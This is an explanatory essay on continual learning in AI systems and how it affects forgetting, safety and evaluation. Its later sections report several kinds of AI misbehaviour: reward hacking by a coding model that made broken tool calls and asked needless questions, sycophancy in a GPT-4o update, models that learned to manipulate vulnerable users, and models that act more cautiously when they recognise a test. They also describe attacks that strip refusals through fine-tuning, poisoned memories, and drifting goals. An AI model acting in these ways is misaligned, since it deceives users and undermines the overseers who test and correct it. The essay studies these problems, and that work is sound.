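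Deletion works well when somebody can identify the bad note, as with the WebShop entry about clicking through results. Automatic deletion is harder to get right. Lam and colleagues suggest giving each note a weight that shrinks with time, using the same family of curves that Hamilton fitted to the failures of AI agents:

w = e^(−(t/η)^κ)

Here t is the time since the system last retrieved the note, η sets how quickly the weight falls, and κ sets the shape of the curve. The system removes or archives a note when its weight drops below a threshold. If η is 30 days and κ is 1, a note that has not been retrieved for 90 days has a weight of about 5%. This would be sensible for last season's travel plans, but it could also remove a note about a peanut allergy that the user mentioned once in spring. Lam and colleagues present the idea as part of a design and do not test it.

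Their design also checks each new note against trusted facts before saving it. This matters for security as well as accuracy, because attackers can plant false memories that affect an agent in later sessions. Researchers such as Pan, Chen and colleagues (*DriftGuard*, 2026) are developing ways to detect these memories.

Another approach is to leave the notes alone and change the model's instructions. Zhang and colleagues used a program to search for better instructions, and the best ones it found raised accuracy with the damaged streaming notes from 47.9% to 66.3%. These instructions told the model to work out the rule from the examples first and to treat its notes as hints that might be wrong.

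Telling the model to be sceptical was less effective against tool drift. Dabas and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to judge whether each memory was relevant and to ignore the others. Its degradation rate fell from 0.50 to 0.33, still far above the 0.07 it showed with neutral memories. A separate, smaller model used as a filter removed every misleading memory from their scenarios, but this was an easy test because the memories were about private life and the tasks were about work.

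On 50 harder cases, the filter kept only 61% of the relevant memories and let through about 10% of the irrelevant ones. For a meal plan, one relevant memory was that the user follows the ethics of the philosopher Peter Singer. This suggests that the user is vegetarian, but recognizing this requires some knowledge of Singer. A stricter filter would stop more notes about novels from affecting catalogues, but it would probably also discard more notes like this one.

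## What happens when the weights keep changing during use

A model uses its weights to produce every answer, so a lesson stored in them can't be left out of a summary or missed by a search. For the same reason, changing the weights to suit one customer can change the answers everyone else gets.

### Two weights and two customers

A network with only two weights, w₁ and w₂, is enough to show the problem. It multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results:

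output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Suppose the network has to output 1 if a customer's financial year begins in April and 0 if it begins in January. The input x₁ is 1 whenever somebody asks about the first quarter. The input x₂ is 1 if that person is the accountant and 0 otherwise. Each training step changes the weights just enough to get the current example right, and splits the change equally between the weights whose inputs are 1.

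Task A is the accountant's question. Both inputs are 1, and the right output is 1. If both weights start at 0, training raises each to 0.5, and the output becomes 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

Task B is the same question from a customer whose year begins in January, so the inputs are 1 and 0 and the right output is 0. The network gives 0.5. Training lowers w₁ to 0 and leaves w₂ unchanged, because w₂ had no effect on this answer. The new customer now gets the right answer, but the accountant's question gives 0 + 0.5 = 0.5, halfway between the outputs for April and January.

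This is a small-scale example of catastrophic forgetting, and it happened even though the network could have learned both tasks. With weights of 0 and 1, the answer would depend only on who is asking, and both customers would get the right answer. Training on task B alone doesn't find those weights, because any network with w₁ at 0 gets B right and training stops at the nearest one.

If the trainer goes back to task A after each step on task B, the weights move towards 0 and 1.

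| Round | Weights after training on B | Answer to A at that point | Weights after training on A again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.75 |
| 2 | 0 and 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.125 and 0.875 |
| 3 | 0 and 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.0625 and 0.9375 |

The error on A halves in each round and is down to about 0.001 by the tenth.

In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described how a neural network can forget what it has learned when it is trained on something new. They trained a small network on sums that included a one, such as 4 + 1, and then on sums that included a two. Within a few rounds of training on the second set, the network had forgotten almost all of the first. Today's far larger networks still forget. *CLaaS* (2026), which describes a system for training language models on feedback during use, cites evidence that forgetting gets worse as models grow.

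### Replaying old examples

Researchers call the method in the table *replay*, or rehearsal, and the brain seems to do something similar during sleep. Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026) write in *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* that replay became the main defence against forgetting because it worked well in practice. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) describes research in which replay preserved a language model's earlier abilities, while training without it led to catastrophic forgetting.

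The drawback of replay is that somebody has to keep the old examples and train on them again, and the number of examples grows as the model learns more. A modern model has also been through many rounds of training, so a trainer who wants to preserve both its general knowledge and its tendency to follow instructions has to replay some material for each. People who download a model with public weights usually don't have its training data.

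One way around this is to have the model write its own practice examples before the new training starts. The trainer would give the small network the accountant's question, record its answer of 1, and use that as the old example. Training on such examples preserves the model's mistakes along with its knowledge.

Many systems replay old material after a fixed number of training steps, but some steps change the weights much more than others. In *FOREVER*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) schedule replay by how much the weights have changed, so replay happens later when the change is small. They found that this consistently reduced forgetting in models with 0.6 to 13 billion weights.

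### Protecting important weights

Other methods do without the old examples and penalise changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. The best known is *elastic weight consolidation*, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017. In simplified form, training on task B looks for the weights that minimise:

error on B + λ × Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is the value of weight i after task A, Fᵢ measures how sensitive the old answers are to that weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty acts like a spring pulling each weight back toward its old value, with stiffer springs on the more important weights.

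In the small network, both weights mattered equally for task A, so Fᵢ is 1 for each. With λ at 1 and the error on B squared, training settles on weights of 0.25 and 0.5. The network then outputs 0.75 for the accountant's question and 0.25 for the other customer's. Neither answer is exact, but both are right when rounded. A stronger penalty makes the accountant's answer more accurate and the other customer's less accurate, but the two errors add up to 0.5 whatever the value of λ.

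The penalty keeps training from reaching the perfect weights because it treats each weight separately. Task A only requires the two weights to add up to 1, so w₂ could rise as w₁ falls, but the penalty resists both changes. A penalty on changes to the sum would let training reach the perfect weights, 0 and 1. In a network with a billion weights, however, tracking every pair would take about half a billion billion numbers.

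### Changing a small part of the network

A new lesson would do no damage if it could go into weights that the old lessons don't use. For example, the small network could have a third input that is 1 only for the new customer. Setting that input's weight to −0.5 gives the new customer 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and the accountant still gets 1.

LoRA, a widely used method, freezes a model's original weights and trains a small added set. Models trained this way tend to forget less than models trained the ordinary way, but also to learn less. The added weights still affect answers unrelated to the new training.

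In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues tried to confine each lesson to a smaller part of the model. They replaced one layer in the middle of a language model with a table of a million memory slots, each holding trainable numbers. Each token uses a tiny fraction of the slots.

Training every slot that the new text used still caused catastrophic forgetting, because some slots do general work such as handling grammar. The researchers therefore scored each slot by how specific it was to the new text:

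score = (slot's share of all use in the new text) × log((N + 1)/(n + 1))

N is the number of batches of ordinary text used for comparison (1,000), and n is how many of those batches used the slot. The logarithm is about 0.1 for a slot used in 900 batches and about 5.3 for a slot used in four. If the new text uses both slots equally often, the rarer one scores about 50 times higher. Training then changes only the highest-scoring slots.

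Lin and colleagues taught a model 1,000 trivia facts, one at a time, using several rewordings of each. They then tested it on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions, to see how much it had forgotten.

| Method | What each training step can change | Fall in score on the separate questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full finetuning | All the weights | 89% |
| LoRA | A small added set of weights | 71% |
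| Sparse memory finetuning | 500 memory slots | 11% |

The sparse method learned at least as many of the new facts as the others. Part of its advantage came from a simpler optimizer, the procedure that turns errors into changes to the weights. When the researchers used the same optimizer for the other two methods, both forgot less but also learned less. With it, LoRA scored at most 0.58 on the new facts, while the sparse method scored over 0.7.

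The model had only 1.3 billion weights, and the researchers tested only factual learning. They acknowledge that a system can already handle new facts by storing them as text and looking them up. They hope the method will eventually help with skills such as programming, which are harder to write down.

Their model also had its memory table from the start, but *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added memory layers to models that had already been trained. It again found very little forgetting, whereas fully finetuned models learned little and became much worse at school mathematics.

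When a model can no longer produce a fact reliably, its weights may still hold some trace of it. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) found that earlier learning reduced the training needed to relearn a fact by about 18%. The saving was less than one training step, because these facts took only about four steps to learn.

### Parts that learn at different speeds

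McClelland and colleagues theorize that the brain limits forgetting by combining a fast learning system with a slow one. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea within a single network. They point out that an ordinary language model works at only two speeds. One part responds afresh to each context, while the weights that store its knowledge never change after training.

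Their model, HOPE, has parts that update at speeds in between. The parts that update more often adapt quickly but soon lose what they learned, while the slower ones keep it for longer. When a fast part loses something, a slower one may still have it and can pass it back, so the network can partly recover what it has forgotten. Behrouz and colleagues report promising results on tasks such as learning a new language and answering questions about unfamiliar texts, but they describe their models as proofs of concept.

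Dorovatas and colleagues think that any method that keeps updating the main network will be prone to forgetting. They propose saving new experience in a separate memory and updating the weights only occasionally, once there is enough experience to replay. The accountant's correction would then work on Tuesday as a stored memory, and an update weeks later might build a more general lesson from it into the weights. They don't think the separate memory is enough by itself, because it either grows without limit or has to discard information. Their paper describes this design but does not test it.

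### Networks that stop learning

A network that trains for a very long time can also lose its ability to learn new things, which researchers call *loss of plasticity*. Dohare, Hernandez Garcia and colleagues demonstrated this with image recognition and reinforcement learning in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024). In the image test, a network learned to tell two kinds of object apart, then another two, and so on through thousands of pairs. An earlier version of the study reported that accuracy on new pairs fell from 89% near the start to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a simple network with no middle layers.

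One cause is that many of the network's units stop responding to any input, so training can no longer adjust them. The researchers' remedy, *continual backpropagation*, adds a step to ordinary training that regularly resets a small fraction of the least-used units to random values. The network then keeps its ability to learn.

One of the researchers was Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. He has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with Khurram Javed to build agents that never stop learning. Sequoia Capital's interview with them, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, reports Sutton's view that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation.

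The two-weight network supports Sutton's view that forgetting isn't inevitable, since some values of its weights would have served both customers. The experiments on plasticity show that resetting units keeps a network able to learn, but they don't show that it prevents forgetting. Resetting little-used units could even cause some forgetting, because a unit that matters only when the accountant closes the books each March may look useless for the other eleven months.

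Sutton also argues that agents should learn continually because the world is so much more complex than any agent that an agent's knowledge can only be approximate. The agent therefore has to keep adjusting its knowledge to the part of the world it is in. On this view, it is acceptable for an agent to forget things it no longer needs. That seems reasonable for a robot that has moved to another factory, but a commercial assistant has less freedom to forget because it may serve customers with different financial years on the same afternoon.

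### When updating makes a system more reliable

A fixed model can get worse at a job when the job changes. At Bosch, 25 new product configurations entered production over five years, while earlier ones stayed in use. The company wanted a model to predict from sensor data when machines needed maintenance. The model had to learn each new configuration without forgetting the others, and the machines produced too much data for Bosch to store it all and retrain from scratch.

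*Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) compared continual learning methods with alternatives such as ordinary finetuning and a separate model for each configuration. The continual methods made better predictions and reduced cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to the alternatives.

This is good evidence that a system whose weights keep changing can do a practical job well for years. However, several of the alternatives also learned from new data, so the 40% reflects how well the system updated more than the fact that it updated. Some of the savings may also come from robust optimization, which the continual methods used to make decisions that hold up when conditions turn out worse than expected.

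Operators can eventually check a maintenance model's predictions against what happens to the machines. Even so, *InCLAD* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn to spot faulty products, found that performance depended on how the sequence of tasks was arranged as well as on the system. It warns that such systems can accumulate errors if nobody closely monitors changes in production, and recommends regular audits on recent data. Even a useful update creates another problem, because existing tests and approvals apply to the old weights. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes this as a bigger obstacle than computing time.

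Language models can also improve through practice if software can check their answers. In *Continuous Learning from Executable Environments* (2026), models practised predicting what short programs would print and using the text editor Vim. Software generated the tasks and checked the answers, and the models then trained on the verified practice. Their results on a separate exam improved over the first two rounds of program practice and the first round of Vim practice. The researchers couldn't measure whether further rounds would help. They also say the first Vim round was closer to copying a larger model than to learning from the model's own experience.

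### How harmless training can weaken refusals

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but later training can weaken this tendency even if nobody intends it to. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023). After they trained Llama 2 on a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, its rate of harmful answers to dangerous requests rose from 0.3% to about 16%. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate rose from about 6% to about 32%.

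Training on some harmless examples damages a model's safety far more than training on others. In *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024), Luxi He, Mengzhou Xia and Peter Henderson searched harmless data for the 100 examples that the model processed most like harmful ones. After training on these, Llama 2 complied with more than 70% of harmful requests, compared with less than 20% after training on randomly chosen examples. Many of the 100 were lists or mathematics questions.

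Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. A refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens of the answer. A model that begins with "I can't" usually goes on to refuse, and one that begins with "Sure, here is" usually goes on to help. Training on thousands of helpful answers makes helpful openings more likely, even for dangerous requests. When the researchers limited how far new training could change the opening tokens, the models kept more of their refusals.

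The model's general character can change too. Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher (2025) trained five models to answer more warmly and sympathetically. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, they report that the models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. The warm models were more likely to endorse users' false beliefs, especially when the user sounded sad. Their scores on standard ability tests stayed much the same, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the change.

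Training a model on narrowly harmful data can have much wider effects. Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write code with hidden security flaws, and some of them then gave malicious advice or said that AI should enslave humans. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the version *Nature* published in 2026, reports that the worst-affected models gave such answers in up to half of the test cases. The wider effects disappeared when the training examples showed users asking for insecure code for a computer security class. What the models learned therefore depended on the code's apparent purpose as well as the code itself.

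An attacker can remove a model's refusals with very little training material. Microsoft's *A one-prompt attack that breaks LLM safety alignment* (2026) rewarded models for complying with a single request, for a fake news article that could cause panic. This made 15 models more willing to help with other kinds of harm not included in the training.

These results don't mean that every update makes a model less safe. Commercial models go through several rounds of training and still refuse many dangerous requests. Most of the experiments also left out precautions that developers normally take. When Qi and colleagues used a form of replay, mixing examples of refusals into the new data, they restored much of the lost caution, but not all. An assistant that learned from ordinary customers would need similar protection, because nearly all its practice would be in being helpful.

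### Products that train on what users do

Recommendation systems have learned during use for years. *Monolith* (2022), by Zhuoran Liu and colleagues at ByteDance, describes one that updates the numbers representing individual users and items every few minutes. Its other weights change more slowly, so the live system receives new values for them only about once a day. To keep the system fast, the researchers accepted that a crash would occasionally lose a day's updates for some users. A bad update that leads to a dull video recommendation does little harm, so this product can tolerate errors that an accountant's AI assistant could not.

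Among language models, Cursor's are the clearest example. Before Composer, the company used the same approach for Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), Cursor said that releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next step took one and a half to two hours. The article gives a simple example of a reward. A suggestion earns 0.75 if the programmer accepts it and −0.25 if they reject it, and making no suggestion earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for a suggestion is:

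0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor reported that a new version made 21% fewer suggestions and that programmers accepted them 28% more often.

Composer's rewards were harder to get right. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases of *reward hacking*, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted. In the first, Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer called a tool incorrectly. These broken calls couldn't lower Composer's reward the way a failed task could, so it learned to make them on tasks it would probably fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

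In the other, subtler case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so a bad edit could lower the reward but asking the user a question could not. Composer began to ask for clarification when an edit looked risky. This is often sensible, but the reward never discouraged further questions, and the share of responses that included edits began to fall sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

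In both cases, a flaw in the reward, not forgetting, caused a change in behaviour that nobody had chosen, so replay and protected weights would not have prevented it. Jackson and colleagues argue that such problems are at least easier to notice with real users than in a simulation, because people who need their code to work complain when it doesn't.

Cursor also tries to train each version on answers that the same version produced, which may help limit forgetting. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal found that reinforcement learning on a model's own answers caused less forgetting than training it to copy supplied answers. There are many ways to do a new task well, and reinforcement learning tended to find one close to what the model already did.

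### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users don't always complain when a model gets worse. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that was much more *sycophantic*, or eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

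OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked good separately. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how a modest change of this kind can reverse what training rewards. Suppose an honest criticism of a user's business plan scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.3 on user ratings, while flattery scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings make up a share s of the total reward, the totals are:

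honest criticism: 0.8(1 − s) + 0.3s = 0.8 − 0.5s

flattery: 0.6(1 − s) + 0.9s = 0.6 + 0.3s

Honest criticism earns more than flattery only while s is below 0.25. Above that, every further round of training pushes the model towards flattery.

OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the update. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the favourable results, a decision it later called wrong. The user trial was a particularly weak check because it measured much the same kind of approval that had helped cause the problem. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

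Training on approval can lead to worse behaviour than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained models on ratings from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate users to get better ratings. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to this, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. A test on a small sample of users could easily miss this.

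OpenAI trained the new version of GPT-4o before releasing it as a single update, so the model's weights did not change as it talked to users. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model's behaviour was a problem, and that night it changed the model's instructions to limit the harm. On Monday the company began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI could reverse the change this quickly because it still had the earlier weights and had given everyone the same new ones. If it had given each user a private copy that learned from their own ratings, the copies would have changed at different times and by different amounts. The users whose copies flattered them most might also have been the least likely to complain.

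## Testing a system that changes after the test

OpenAI's tests did not detect GPT-4o's sycophancy, but OpenAI ran them on the same weights that users received. If a model keeps learning after its release, even a perfect test covers only weights that will soon change. Simple statistics shows how much a developer loses as a result, and provides the strongest argument for keeping a model fixed.

### What 3,000 clean trials show

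Suppose an insurer gives an AI system 3,000 claims to assess, and it gets every one right. Its failure rate may be zero, but a system that makes rare mistakes could also have passed. If it fails on each claim with probability p, its chance of getting n claims right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, the insurer sets this chance at 5%:

(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

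The insurer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, because a system that failed more often would have had less than a 5% chance of passing.

*Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (Cook, 2010) derives a shortcut called the *rule of three* from the same equation. After n trials without a failure, the failure rate is probably below 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons, who might otherwise take a run of successful operations as proof that a technique is safe. After 30 operations without a complication, the true rate could still be about 10%.

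The insurer can use the rule without knowing how the system works. At 100,000 claims a day, a failure rate of 0.1% means 100 mistakes a day. Under this rule, showing the 99.999% accuracy that Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan mention for high-stakes work would take about 300,000 trials without a failure.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that the probability of failure stays constant, as O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* explains. It also assumes that the test claims are representative of the claims the system will handle in use. Three thousand versions of one burst-pipe claim would reveal little about how the system handles car accidents or other kinds of claim.

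The insurer's bound holds only while both the system and its conditions stay the same. A fixed model without persistent memory helps keep the probability of error constant, since nothing inside it changes between the test and the day a customer uses it. But it can't keep the tested claims representative of later ones. If a new law changes what insurers must pay for flood damage, the same weights will start giving wrong answers, and the old test result will no longer apply.

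### The assumption that learning breaks

After the system learns from Monday's claims, its failure rate may be different on Tuesday. The 3,000 trials still show that Monday's version was good, but they support a conclusion about Tuesday's version only if the insurer knows how much one day of learning can change the failure rate.

Suppose the insurer knew that each nightly update could turn a right answer into a wrong one on at most 0.01% of claims. After 30 nights, the failure rate could have risen by at most 0.3 percentage points, so the bound would have risen from 0.1% to 0.4%. The test result would become less informative gradually, and the insurer could work out when to repeat the test.

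Fazl Barez proposed limits like these, called *drift bounds*, in the January 2026 article for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. A deployed model would have to stay within a measurable distance of the version that testers examined, and they would have to test it again if it went further. Barez acknowledges that nobody has fully developed the idea. The main difficulty is choosing what to measure, because a small change to the weights can have a large effect on a few answers, as in the network with two weights.

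The insurer could instead run the old and new versions on the same claims and count the changed decisions. Software can do this without anyone judging which decision is right. But to show that fewer than 0.1% of decisions have changed, the insurer needs another 3,000 claims on which both versions agree. The method also suits yes-or-no decisions better than written advice, since a language model may word the same advice differently each time.

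### What retesting can restore

A new set of 3,000 clean trials restores the bound only for the version tested. If the insurer tests once a month and a serious fault is equally likely to appear at any time, the fault will affect customers for an average of two weeks before the next test. The insurer may never discover a fault that appears and disappears between tests.

Even a well-timed test can miss a rare fault. If an update makes the system fail on 0.01% of claims, 3,000 trials have only a 26% chance of including a failure. Repeated testing also gives bad versions more chances to pass. Suppose a developer produces 20 versions, each with a failure rate of 0.1%. Each has a 5% chance of passing, so there is a 64% chance that at least one will. A developer who keeps updating and releases the first version that passes can't claim the usual 95% confidence.

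Stephanie Chan argues in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a lecture given at Harvard and Stanford in February 2026, that current evaluation methods are too expensive to run continually. Cursor does test Composer in every five-hour cycle, but it checks for a significant decline, which takes far fewer trials than ruling out a rare disaster.

Chan also warns that models may adapt to tests they meet repeatedly, especially if they learn from the results. Barez describes a second problem, in which a model learns to recognise the formal style of a test and behaves more cautiously than it does with customers. Testers can avoid the first problem by testing a copy with learning switched off and then deleting the copy. This doesn't help with the second if the model has already learned from ordinary use what a test looks like.

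Some less demanding checks may help between full tests. Chan suggests *metamorphic testing*, which checks whether answers that should match do match. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night, even if the laws change, so a tester can look for differences without knowing what the current law requires. But a car that ignored red lights both day and night would pass this test. Chan notes that nobody has yet applied such methods to continual learning, and that they are probably not enough.

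Barez hopes researchers will learn to inspect a model's internal mechanisms after every update. If 50 features of the model produced its refusals, software could check those 50 instead of testing the model with thousands of dangerous requests. Barez compares this to checking that a car's brakes are still connected to its wheels. Current methods mostly describe a model at one moment, so tracking a mechanism through a million updates is still a research problem.

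### Testing whole histories

The insurer could also recover a constant probability by defining a trial as six months of claims, corrections and updates, always starting from the same released system. If 3,000 independent and representative trials passed without a serious failure, the rule of three would again apply, and would put the chance of a serious failure in a customer's first six months below about 0.1%, even though the system kept changing during that time.

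This would take 1,500 years of simulated use. Computers can run many histories at once and much faster than real time, so the length alone doesn't rule it out. Making the histories realistic is harder. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay by Subramani and colleagues (2026), points out that developers can invent a memory store as large as a real one, but can hardly reproduce the chains of cause and effect that build up over months of work. In real use, people react to the system's answers, and the system then learns from their reactions.

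In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues propose a version of this approach. They would run a system through many long simulated histories, pausing its learning at intervals to measure its abilities and tendencies. They would then use the results to train a second system to forecast how a deployed copy will change. The method would also apply to written memory. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) recommends varying the memory settings, the order in which users reveal things about themselves, and the pauses between sessions. It adds that simulated users can't show whether real people would become distressed or dependent.

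Pacchiardi and colleagues explain why even thousands of good histories may not be enough. The halfway learner that learns from its own output, for example, ends near 1 or near 0 depending on which side of 0.5 it starts. A tester who started every run between 0.6 and 0.9 would see them all end near 1, and might conclude that the learner always does. No number of runs from that range could prove this, since a single run that ended near 0 would disprove it. An attacker would look for the starting points that the tester had missed.

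They therefore recommend choosing update rules that are easier to test. Under a *contractive* rule, differences between copies shrink when the copies have the same experiences. The halfway learner's rule is contractive when its observations come from outside. Developers could also limit how much experience a system accumulates, or have software pause learning when forecasts become unreliable. The researchers argue for this programme but don't test it, and they accept that some useful learning systems may be too unpredictable.

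### Kinds of update

Subramani and colleagues classify updates in three ways that affect how long a test result stays useful. Updates are *bounded* if they can take a system only a limited distance from the tested version, and *unbounded* if there is no limit. They are *legible* if people can read and understand them, and *opaque* if people can't. They are *individual* if they affect one copy of the system, and *shared* if they affect many.

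The accountant's note about the financial year is legible and individual. It is also bounded in practice, because deleting the notes restores the model the developer tested. Composer's updates are opaque and shared, and only Cursor's tests limit how far they can change the model over hundreds of cycles. All three distinctions are matters of degree. For example, a store of 50,000 notes is legible in principle, but people may not have time to read it.

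Subramani and colleagues consider unbounded, opaque updates by far the most dangerous, and even more dangerous when many copies share them. A shared update can harm everyone at once, but the developer has only one new version to test.

### How goals could change after release

A system could keep all its abilities and still become unreliable if it began to pursue different goals. Seth Herd (2025) argues in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* that learning a new fact can change a system's goals even if its basic values stay the same. A child who learns that meat comes from killing animals may become a vegetarian without caring about animals any more than before. A model trained to be honest and helpful to people might conclude that some AI systems count as people. If it saved this conclusion, its old values would apply to many new cases.

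A fixed model could reach the same conclusion during a conversation but would lose it when the session ended. Herd accepts that most of what an agent learns will be harmless, such as where to file a report. It is hard to block the dangerous lessons without also blocking useful ones, because both can look like ordinary facts. Herd has only anecdotal evidence of such changes in existing models and calls for experiments.

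Subramani and colleagues describe three ways a system's goals could change. In the first, the system learns bad lessons from its work. Developers have less control over what a system encounters in use than over its training material. People face similar pressures. Lawyers who bill by the hour may become less honest about how they spend their time, and writers paid for clicks may come to care less about accuracy. Composer's habit of asking questions to avoid risky edits was a mild case of a system adapting to its rewards.

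In the second route, called *value systematization*, a system thinks about its values and replaces several of them with one simpler principle. A person with ordinary moral views might notice that most of those views concern welfare and decide that only welfare matters. This could lead to kinder treatment of animals or, in an extreme form, to the view that killing everyone would be good because it would end suffering. A system might start thinking about its values this way when two of its goals conflict or when it faces a situation its developers never considered.

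Goals could also spread between copies through shared notes or shared weights. The AI safety researcher Alex Mallen argues that goals about influencing the future are especially likely to spread, because a copy that has them has a reason to pass them on. Legible notes make this easier to notice, but text files are also easier to copy than weights.

These routes are plausible, but there is little evidence for them in working products. In a small survey of AI safety researchers, *Perspectives on continual learning*, eight of nine expected agents that learn continually to reflect on their goals. Only three of seven expected this to significantly change the goals of the first systems able to do most human jobs. The survey's organisers call it low-effort, and with so few answers it mainly shows that informed people disagree.

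Subramani and colleagues also expect continual learning to bring some safety benefits. Readable memories would give developers another way to see what an agent knows and is planning. If an agent misbehaved in a new situation, developers could correct it quickly instead of waiting for the next version. An honest agent that remembered its earlier actions could also give a better account of them. Subramani and colleagues think companies may keep the least restricted learners for internal use and release tested snapshots to the public as fixed models.

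### People also learn after they qualify

Barez compares current evaluations to a driving test, and a continually learning model to a car that rebuilds its own engine after passing. But the driver also changes after the test, which is desirable because new drivers have more accidents than experienced ones. Doctors and pilots also keep learning after they qualify, and people still rely on them, so continual change does not by itself make a system unreliable.

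One way to deal with this change is *probation*, a period of closer supervision or stricter rules. In Britain, a driver who gets six penalty points within two years of passing the test loses the licence and has to pass it again. Employers often supervise new staff closely for their first few months and can dismiss them more easily during that time.

Airline pilots take regular checks throughout their careers. In Europe they normally have a proficiency check every six months, usually in a simulator, where examiners can stage emergencies that a pilot may never meet in service, such as an engine failure at take-off. They also have a yearly check on an ordinary flight, which shows how they work day to day.

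Doctors in the United Kingdom have to *revalidate*, normally every five years, through yearly appraisals rather than an exam. The appraisals draw on feedback from patients and colleagues, complaints, and serious incidents. These show how a doctor does real work over a long period, although a doctor can be out of date in ways that neither patients nor colleagues notice.

Research on doctors supports such checks. Niteesh Choudhry, Robert Fletcher and Stephen Soumerai (2005) reviewed 62 studies of how doctors' experience relates to the quality of their care. In 32 of them, doctors with more years in practice did worse on every measure. This may be due more to a failure to keep up than to harmful learning, since older doctors trained under older standards. If so, fixed models could also fall behind as standards change.

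None of these checks involves anywhere near 3,000 trials. By the same calculation, handling 20 simulated emergencies correctly shows only that a pilot's failure rate is below about 14%. Passengers accept such a small test because examiners know a lot about people in general. Skills usually fade slowly, so a pilot who can land with one engine today will almost certainly be able to do so next week. Colleagues in the cockpit can also often see when something is wrong.

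AI systems may lack this background. One night's training can change a model's behaviour on thousands of unrelated tasks, and standard tests may miss the change, as they did with Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models. A person who passes a hard exam can usually do the easier parts of the job, but a model that proves a theorem may still fail at something a trainee finds simple. Pilots also risk their lives when they make mistakes, and doctors risk their careers, whereas the people and companies behind an AI system bear responsibility for its mistakes.

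AI systems also have an advantage over people. Testers can examine a system 3,000 times in one afternoon, make an exact copy of the version that passed, and restore last month's version if the system gets worse. They can't do any of this with a pilot. Human licensing shows that people can safely rely on something that keeps learning, but a check every six months may not be enough for a system that changes every night.

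### Shared faults and separate faults

Faults also spread differently in a profession than in a fixed model, because doctors have different weaknesses while all copies of the model have the same ones. Suppose training has a 5% chance of leaving a model with a serious fault, and 1,000 hospitals use the model. If it is fixed, there is a 95% chance that no hospital has the fault and a 5% chance that they all do. If each hospital's copy learns separately and has an independent 5% chance of developing a serious fault, about 50 hospitals will have one, and the chance that none will is practically zero.

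The average number of faulty copies is 50 in both cases, but the risks differ. A shared fault can do harm everywhere at once, and an attacker who learns to exploit one copy can exploit them all. With separate faults, hospitals can compare their results, and if one copy fails, the other copies can keep working.

A fixed model is much easier to test and repair. The developer can run 3,000 trials once, and a repair that works at one hospital works at all of them. If 1,000 copies each learn separately, the developer needs three million trials to get the same assurance about each copy, and has to repeat them as the copies change. A repair that works on one copy may also fail on another that has learned different things.

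Chan imagines that every Fortune 500 company has its own model that updates every minute. That would produce 720,000 versions a day, and testing each one 3,000 times would take more than two billion trials a day. Pacchiardi and colleagues conclude that testing after every update isn't feasible when systems adapt often and to individual users.

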